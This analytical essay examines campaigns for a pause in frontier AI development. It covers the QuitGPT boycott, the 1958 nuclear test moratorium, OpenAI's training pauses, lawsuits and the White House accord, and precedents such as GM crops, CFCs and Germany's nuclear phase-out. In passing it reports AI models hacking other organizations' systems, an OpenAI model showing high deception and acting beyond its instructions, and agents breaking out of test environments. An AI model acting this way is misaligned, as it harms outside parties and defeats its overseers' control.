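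The campaign's own count is also a poor guide to how many people quit ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that the total of more than 1.5 million included people who had canceled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, noticed that ticking any one of several boxes seemed to be enough to be counted. Even if all 1.5 million had quit, they would have been only one in 600 of ChatGPT's weekly users, which IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) puts at 900 million. By September OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, which gives no sign of lasting damage, although that figure includes its other products and so is not strictly comparable.

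The effect on Anthropic was easier to see. Its chatbot, Claude, reached the top of the American App Store on February 28, and Claude's American downloads over the week were roughly 20 times January's level. Similarweb, the analytics company that supplied the download figure, cautioned that there may have been other causes. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, says that most of those who left ChatGPT had been using it for free, though many had canceled paid accounts. The commenter on the forum pointed out that losing free users might save OpenAI money on computing, unless the company also lost investors' trust.

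The QuitGPT boycott did not slow the development of frontier models. It protested a military contract and moved customers from one frontier laboratory to another. Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted the boycott, argued that effective boycotts are narrow and easy, and the ease of switching to Claude was a large part of this one's appeal. A boycott in support of a pause would have to cover every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Customers would then have to give up the best chatbots, which they could keep using during a training pause.

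A more promising use of the tactic would be to reward the first company to promise the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race asks for. The two campaigns already share some supporters, since QuitGPT members joined the March 2026 march in San Francisco (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*). But workers whose employers choose their software could not take part, and a conditional promise would not by itself stop any training.

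## Who has the power to grant an AI pause?

No one person can halt frontier AI the way President Eisenhower could halt American nuclear tests. The US government comes closest, because the leading American companies must obey its laws, but it would probably need a new law to make them stop. Company heads can pause their own training within days, as OpenAI's have done, but they cannot make their rivals stop.

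### How three governments stopped testing

In the 1950s the American government owned its nuclear weapons program. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, held the bomb material, paid the laboratories and ran the tests, and the president approved each test series. The Soviet and British governments controlled their own programs just as tightly. A halt to testing therefore needed only a decision from each of the three governments, and no legislature had to vote.

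On March 31, 1958, having just finished a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the West to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most violations. On August 22, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations began on October 31, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

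Eisenhower overruled influential people, including the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. He told supporters of testing that the new bombs were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion. That remark and Knopf's finding that protest pushed a test halt to the top of the administration's list are good evidence that public pressure influenced him. Diplomats' worries about looking worse than Moscow also pushed him toward a halt, as did his science advisers' view that the country could safely stop testing.

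Both sides hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower kept to the suspension anyway. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, so the moratorium then depended on little more than each government's word. France, which had not agreed to suspend testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

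Government decisions both started and ended the moratorium. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced new tests, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later, and the first took place on September 15.

### How many developers would have to stop?

Perhaps a dozen developers work at the frontier of AI, so the common objection that there are too many for anyone to stop is exaggerated there. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four big laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The rest are Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

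The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The United States has used this bottleneck since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Control is much looser over models behind the frontier. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that rivaled OpenAI's first reasoning model, which OpenAI had unveiled about four months earlier. Costs also fall as methods improve, so a latecomer can match an older frontier model for much less than the first company paid. Because developers work under several governments, staff and money could move to a country without a pause.

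This dispersion limits how long a pause could last more than whether one could start. If the leading companies stopped, nobody would advance the frontier until the best of the others caught up. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that reducing the risk from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. A few American companies could therefore bring about a six-month halt but not a ten-year one.

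### When a company stops itself

OpenAI is the best recent example of a company restraining itself. In July 2026, one of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

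OpenAI's pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for good results. Some work resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to the Chinese business report 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

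In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, as reports of AI agents going rogue mounted, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

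These decisions show that executives can act quickly, without waiting for a vote or a treaty. But withholding GPT-6.1 only prevented its release. OpenAI still had the trained model, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outsiders also could do little to check OpenAI's reasons. Some commentators suspected that the company was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Slowing down may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed.

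A longer pause would be expensive for a company acting alone, because customers, researchers and investors could leave for a rival that was still improving its models. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were already disappointed.

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change "who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Every company can use this argument to excuse itself, so it deserves suspicion, but it is sound, if incomplete. If a rival builds the same dangerous model a few months later, the pause gains only those months. They may still be useful if the company uses them to find a flaw that its rivals can also fix.

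### Would the companies stop together?

Stop the AI Race tries to solve this problem by demanding a conditional pause. A company that promised one would not have to pause until its last rival had made the same promise. Eisenhower's August 1958 offer to suspend nuclear tests was also conditional, but it depended on only one adversary, the Soviet Union.

PauseAI pointed out in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already backed a pause in principle. But Dada reported that none of the companies publicly answered the San Francisco marchers in March. In a signed statement in July, senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

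On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had publicly endorsed it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. According to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. His objection mattered because Nvidia controls much of the supply of chips.

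The four men endorsed something well short of a pause. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast. In a second essay, at the end of November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation instead, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this limit as one of five principles. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause first and then seek an international agreement.

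Even a modest joint slowdown may be illegal. On September 18, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down and that this made AI subscriptions less valuable. Their lawsuit targets the coordination that a conditional promise depends on. The customers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

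AI companies may need the government's permission to agree on a pause, even if all of them are willing, whereas in 1958 no law prevented rival governments from agreeing to stop nuclear testing. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some conversations about safety, and Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse.

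### What can Washington do?

President Trump has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not specifically AI that surpasses human ability.

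The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They must also set minimum standards for oversight by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that reviews by company boards are due in January.

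A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and the published commitments do not require anyone to stop training. The auditors could still matter later, because a pause would need people who know what is happening inside the laboratories. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A president who wanted a pause could press for one. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. But a company barred from selling a model can still train it. A direct order to stop training would probably end up in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

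Congress could grant that authority or impose a pause itself, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would. Congress had not regulated frontier AI by November, when Democrats won back control of both chambers. But Trump could veto a pause, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The freeze campaign had an easier task in Congress than AI pause campaigns do. Congress had to approve public money for the MX missile every year, so opponents could limit the missile by persuading enough members to refuse. AI companies train models with private money, so Congress has no comparable budget to withhold, and training can continue if Congress does nothing.

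### States, courts and foreign regulators

Some states are trying to restrain AI through the courts. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. States and towns can also obstruct data centers, as local votes did in November.

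The request closest to a pause came on November 12, when four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked for an order stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

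The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice that breaks another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. The first two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or comfort of the community.

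The complaint makes good use of the companies' own words, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But a warning about AI in general does not show that a particular model will cause harm, or that stopping five companies would prevent it. The nonprofits may also struggle to show that they have the right to sue, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. This requirement probably explains why they say they had to divert resources from other work.

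The hacking claims look stronger because they concern events that have already happened. A judge who accepted them could order better containment without pausing development. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Foreign regulators also have power, but mostly over their own markets. The EU's AI Office has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organizations, although lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. The act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe, but the developer could keep training it in California. The United Nations can host negotiations, but it cannot impose a pause on the United States or China, since each can veto a binding Security Council resolution. A treaty would still depend on governments being able to control their own companies.

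### Marching on a company or on a capitol

Protesters have direct leverage over elected officials, who need their votes, as Reagan's advisers knew in 1984. Protesters outside OpenAI's office lack that leverage over Sam Altman, because he does not need their votes and most of them are not shareholders in the company.

Pressure on companies works through people whose cooperation they need. Employees can resign, customers can leave, and investors may worry about lawsuits. In September, Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff after resignations, warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. The influence of these events on him is better documented than that of any march, though executives, like presidents, have reasons not to credit protesters.

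Companies' fear of government may matter even more. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they had not chosen. When the September essay appeared, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. On this view, marching on a company works partly by showing politicians that restraining it would win votes.

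A company head can agree to pause overnight, but the company can reverse that decision at its next board meeting or funding round. At the March protest, organizers accused Anthropic of dropping a promise to pause under certain conditions. A law takes much longer to win, but it also binds competitors, which removes a company's strongest commercial reason for refusing to pause.

### Do more targets mean more chances?

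Campaigners can reply that having many possible decision-makers is an advantage. Anti-nuclear activists had few others to appeal to if the president ignored them, while AI campaigners can try a state attorney general, a judge, an EU regulator or a worried executive. One success could encourage others.

The reply works for slowing AI down, because a single lawsuit or canceled release can cause delay even if every other effort fails. It is weaker for a pause, which requires every leading developer to stop. If each of the four big American laboratories independently had a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four would agree would be about 6 percent.

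Their decisions affect one another. Within nine hours of Amodei endorsing a slower pace, three rivals did the same, so one well-timed commitment may make the others much more likely. But endorsing a slower pace required no sacrifice from them that day, and agreeing to stop would be harder.

Success in several places could still help campaigners win a single national rule. When Florida asked a court to restrain OpenAI, the company said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". Businesses that face different orders in different courts often come to prefer one federal law, which would give campaigners a target more like the one anti-nuclear campaigners had in 1958. But the companies would also help write that law, and they could support it because it let them keep training.

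## What happened when campaigns asked governments to restrain private industries?

Private companies build frontier AI, so campaigns against commercial technologies may be a better guide to a pause than campaigns against weapons. Several campaigns against commercial technologies succeeded. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops from the late 1990s, most of the world gave up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Germany closed its nuclear power stations, and Britain set a legal deadline for ending its contribution to global warming. The successful campaigns usually had two advantages that AI pause campaigners largely lack: a ready substitute for the product they opposed, and officials who already had the power to refuse it.

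### How supermarkets turned against modified crops

Plant breeders applied the recombinant DNA methods of the 1970s to crops, for example by giving maize a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999. Sales of the seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, one of the American companies that led the business, was worth more than $25 billion.

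Much of the European public turned against genetically modified crops, although nobody had shown that the crops made anyone ill. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The first shipments of modified crops reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. People had become less willing to believe official assurances about food, even though neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, but only from 22 to 25 percent in the Netherlands.

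Campaigners used this distrust to press supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British chain, said it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 nearly every major European chain had followed. Mohorčich explains that the supermarket industry had merged into a few large chains that competed fiercely over quality. Each feared losing customers to the others, and all were big enough to dictate terms to their suppliers. Unmodified ingredients were easy to buy, and shoppers hardly noticed the change because the main benefits of modified crops had gone to farmers. Farmers outside Europe then avoided modified seed for fear of losing European buyers.

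*Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) identifies the structure of the food industry as a primary reason for the European campaign's success. The American experience supports this explanation. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compared similar movements in Britain and the United States and found that the British one effectively closed the market to genetically modified foods, while the American one had a negligible impact. This slightly understates the American movement's effect, since Mohorčich credits it with helping to shelve a modified potato and a modified wheat.

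Governments could act because nobody could sell a modified crop in the European Union without approval, and every member state had a say. Groups such as Greenpeace gave skeptical governments scientific papers, which the governments used to raise objections and request more data. By 1998 these requests had halted approvals. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary paper, contains two declarations from June 1999 in which governments made their position public. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified products. Seven other countries, including Germany, intended not to approve any modified product until someone demonstrated that it would not harm health or the environment. Green parties were in the governing coalitions of France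 and Germany at the time.

The EU never formally adopted this halt. The United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization, where a panel found that a moratorium had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. InforMEA reports that the panel blamed the five governments, the European Commission or both.

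The effects have lasted. In 2024 farmers in the EU grew about 70,000 hectares of modified maize, all of it in Spain and Portugal (Anses' *Note d'appui scientifique et technique*, 2026). But the EU lets companies import modified crops for food and animal feed (European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025), so the campaign did more to keep the technology out of Europe's fields than out of its food supply. In June 2026 the EU loosened its rules for plants whose genetic changes could have come from conventional breeding, but kept the strict rules for other modified plants (European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026).

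The illnesses that opponents of genetically modified crops feared have not appeared. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. A campaign can therefore succeed even if no disaster happens and it is wrong about the danger.

### Why DuPont changed sides on CFCs

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical company DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over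 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

Shoppers and manufacturers began turning away from CFC sprays before the federal government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Emissions from American spray cans fell about 40 percent before the ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

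The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a ban on CFCs in sprays, and the CPSC agreed to start work on one. In March 1978, the CPSC and two other federal agencies prohibited all but essential uses of CFCs in sprays. According to the Federal Register (1993), the ban cut CFC use in spray cans by about 95 percent and total American consumption by nearly half. The sacrifice was small because manufacturers could use other gases or hand pumps instead. The EPA told consumers they might not notice any difference.

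The campaign then lost momentum, much as the movement against nuclear testing did after 1963. In 1980 the government proposed extending the restrictions to other uses, and DuPont helped set up a lobbying group to resist. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobbyists were hardly necessary, because the public had lost interest once spray cans no longer contained CFCs. New scientific reports also predicted less damage to the ozone layer, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

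In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. They had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, but the image of a hole alarmed people more than a gradual decline had. In September 1986 DuPont said it would support international limits on CFCs.

DuPont had commercial reasons to do so. The loss of the spray-can market had left American manufacturers with too much capacity, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. The company expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but customers would pay that only if governments took CFCs off the market. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory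 History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Later amendments went further, and the agreement has since ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals (*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018).

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that governments should look for companies that would gain from a regulation. A pause would not give AI companies a more profitable product to replace frontier models. They might save money by ending ever larger training runs, and they could sell their existing models for longer. But their investors are paying for growth, and a company that paused would lose the benefit if even one strong competitor kept training. Firms that sell audits, computer security or specialized AI might gain more, though none of them dominates its market as DuPont did.

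### How Fukushima closed Germany's reactors

The German Greens grew out of the movement against nuclear power. They entered national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and the coalition passed a law to close the country's reactors gradually. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives, which was expected to earn the energy companies around €73 billion in extra profits.

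In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima power station in Japan. Large protests broke out in Germany, where several states were about to vote. Merkel suspended the extension within days and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for a review. Later that month the Greens won power in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy supplies.

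The Fukushima accident frightened people in many countries, but France kept its reactors. Germany reacted differently because it had an earlier phase-out law to return to and a popular anti-nuclear party that could take votes from the government. The anti-nuclear movement is therefore an important part of the explanation, even though it needed the accident to succeed.

Germany could also replace its nuclear power, and did so with coal, gas, imports and a growing supply of wind and solar power. Critics of the phase-out point out that coal plants ran longer as a result. The energy companies sued. The Swedish company Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion. A government that outlawed AI training might face similar claims.

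### What Extinction Rebellion won in 2019

Extinction Rebellion campaigned against fossil fuels, which supply more than four-fifths of the world's energy, long before it marched on Downing Street over AI. In April 2019 its members blocked roads and bridges in central London for over a week, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. A United Nations report had warned the previous October of the damage that even 1.5 degrees of warming would do, and schoolchildren were already striking over the climate, but no single disaster had set off the protests.

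On May 1 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June Britain raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero, meaning that by then the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Many local councils chose an earlier date, often 2030.

The protests may have been less powerful than their timing suggests. In October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion held its first large protest, ministers had already asked their official climate advisers about a net zero target. The advisers recommended one on May 2, 2019, and the protests probably made it easier for politicians to agree quickly.

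Britain also gave itself 31 years to find replacements, and some, such as wind farms and electric cars, were already available. The target did not require any company to stop producing oil, so it is the weakest of the four precedents for a pause, which would require companies to stop something at once.

### How much did protest matter?

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher on a summer program about existential risk, tried to estimate how much protest had contributed to outcomes like these. He was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in his book *The Coming Wave* that useful general-purpose technologies almost always spread. Harrison thought electricity and the printing press were the wrong comparison for AI, because neither giant corporations nor a perceived arms race had driven their development.

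Harrison therefore looked for technologies with commercial or strategic backing similar to AI's and opponents with similar fears. The study then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
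| Europe's halt on approving modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift in response to the nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are judgments, because nobody can observe how often a 1990s Europe without anti-biotech campaigners would have halted approvals. For most cases, Harrison spent only two to four hours reading the history before choosing a range that seemed reasonable. The study contains at least one mistake, dating the Saami Council's letter about the Harvard balloon to February 2022, a year too late. The crop estimate has a better basis, since Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on that history and surveyed six expert historians.

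The British estimate is the highest in the table and looks too high, because the government was already considering the target. But the gap between the two nuclear estimates fits well with the evidence from the Reagan years, when protest did more to bring about talks than treaties.

Even an accurate estimate of this kind would not show whether a crop halt would have happened without the protests. Suppose protest raised the chance of a halt by 40 percentage points. If the chance rose from 10 to 50 percent, the halt would probably not have happened without the protests, but if it rose from 60 to 100 percent, it probably would have. Harrison's first version blurred this distinction by treating the outcome as certain once people had protested. Harrison changed the definition after a reader objected.

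The choice of cases also limits what the estimates can show. Harrison wanted examples in which protest might have helped to restrain a technology, so movements that achieved nothing were unlikely to be included. The study can show that protesters sometimes win against powerful interests, which was enough to answer Suleyman, but not how often they do.

Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests and tried to limit the effect of personal bias. Despite this involvement, Harrison thought that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because few politicians supported one, and that protests were more likely to raise public awareness.

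### Was any of these industries as valuable as AI?

One critic replied that none of these cases resembles AI closely enough, because no earlier industry could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and no government regarded CFCs or modified crops as vital to national competitiveness. The critic thought AI was more like the railroads, and that campaigns would need a clear scientific consensus that AI threatens human survival before politicians would treat it like CFCs.

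Harrison answered that an industry's actual lobbying spending matters more than how much it could spend, and that the fossil fuel and biotech lobbies had spent heavily. German energy companies had tens of billions of euros at stake and still lost. On strategic value, Harrison pointed out that Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control on national security grounds, and that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons essential before Sweden gave up its weapons program in 1968. But Harrison conceded that AI might be more strategically important than any of the other technologies.

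Campaigns have overcome large profits in some cases and strategic arguments in others, but these cases are weaker evidence that a campaign could overcome both at once. Biotech companies expected large profits from modified seed, but European generals did not think the continent's safety depended on it. Generals considered nuclear weapons very important, but governments paid for them, and giving them up would not have eliminated a consumer market. German nuclear power comes closest to combining the two, because it was profitable and useful for energy security. But Germany could buy electricity from other sources, and closing a reactor did not give a rival country a technology that Germany lacked.

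The objection has also become stronger since 2023, when Harrison put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $5 billion, and Monsanto in its prime looked like a comparable opponent. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the two AI companies together took in more than $18 billion.

### Which of these levers exist for AI?

Consumers rejected CFC sprays and genetically modified food because they could buy nearly identical alternatives from the same shelf. The QuitGPT boycott, by contrast, only moved customers from one frontier AI lab to another.

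App stores, cloud computing companies and large employers are possible counterparts to the supermarkets, because they stand between AI laboratories and the people who use their models, and a decision by one of them can affect millions of users. But European supermarkets had no stake in Monsanto's success, while Google trains its own models as well as running an app store and a cloud business. Microsoft and Amazon, the other big cloud companies, have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Hospitals, banks and school systems are more promising because they are only customers. If many of them refused to buy models that outside experts had not approved, laboratories would have a commercial reason to release new models more slowly, though they could still train them.

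The crop campaign benefited most from licensing, which AI campaigners lack. A skeptical government could delay a modified crop by asking another question, because the company could not sell the crop until it answered. American law does not require a license to train a frontier model, so delay by the government helps the companies. A licensing law might be easier to pass than a pause, since legislators could support it without first deciding whether any model was too dangerous. Campaigners could then contest each licensing decision, as they already can when a data center needs a permit.

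European campaigners also benefited from having many governments they could persuade. A few strict countries could hold up approvals for the whole EU, and companies facing different national rules had reason to accept common ones. American states have less leverage over AI training, because a company could leave California for Texas. Restricting the finished product locally is also difficult. Harrison notes that after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400 percent.

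These four cases offer little evidence about liability, because none of the campaigns won mainly by suing companies for damages. In Germany it was the companies that sued. Lawsuits over AI could still discourage investment by making returns less certain. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest against biotechnology weakened its supporters inside the firms and made investment in it seem riskier. Some firms responded by shifting money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. An AI company could likewise respond by moving its work abroad.

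A party like the Greens is the hardest advantage for AI campaigners to reproduce. Germany's voting system gives seats in parliament to parties with as little as 5 percent of the vote, and larger parties often need these small parties to form a government. American elections give small parties almost no seats, so AI campaigners there have to win over politicians in the two major parties. The German route was also slow. The Greens became a national party in 1980 and entered government in 1998, and the last reactor closed in 2023.

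## Is an AI pause as clear and checkable a demand as a test ban?

In the 1950s a government could detect another country's open-air nuclear tests with its own instruments, without that country's cooperation. Nobody can check the training of an AI model so easily. Supporters of a pause also disagree about which training should stop, and the limits that are easiest to check don't cover some of the ways companies now improve their models.

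### Why the 1963 treaty exempted underground tests

A nuclear test happens at one place and one moment. In the open air, it produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. In September 1949, an American plane over the Pacific collected debris from the first Soviet test, and President Truman announced the explosion before Moscow admitted to it.

Underground tests were harder to detect because the debris stayed in the rock. Seismometers recorded the shock, but they also recorded thousands of earthquakes a year, and scientists often could not tell a small bomb from a small earthquake. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions of at least five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious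 tremors.

New evidence soon made the task look harder. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could reduce a bomb's signal a few hundredfold by setting the bomb off in a huge underground cavity. Digging one in secret would have been very difficult, but the possibility gave opponents of a ban a strong argument.

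By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, while Khrushchev, who suspected inspectors of spying, offered two or three. The treaty avoided the dispute by exempting underground tests, as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. It created no inspection body, so each government relied on its own planes, seismometers and, from October 1963, satellites.

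A limit on the size of tests proved harder to check than a ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Much of the disagreement arose because the hard rock at the main Soviet site carried shocks better than the rock in Nevada, so analysts who relied on Nevada's tests overestimated the size of Soviet bombs. Under a complete ban, they would have needed to show only that a bomb had gone off.

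### The freeze as a slogan and as a treaty

Randall Forsberg's 1980 proposal, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, was more detailed than the slogan that came from it. It covered nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Both superpowers would suspend underground tests, stop making material for bombs and keep the number of missile launchers unchanged. Forsberg called this an "essential, verifiable first step" toward smaller arsenals.

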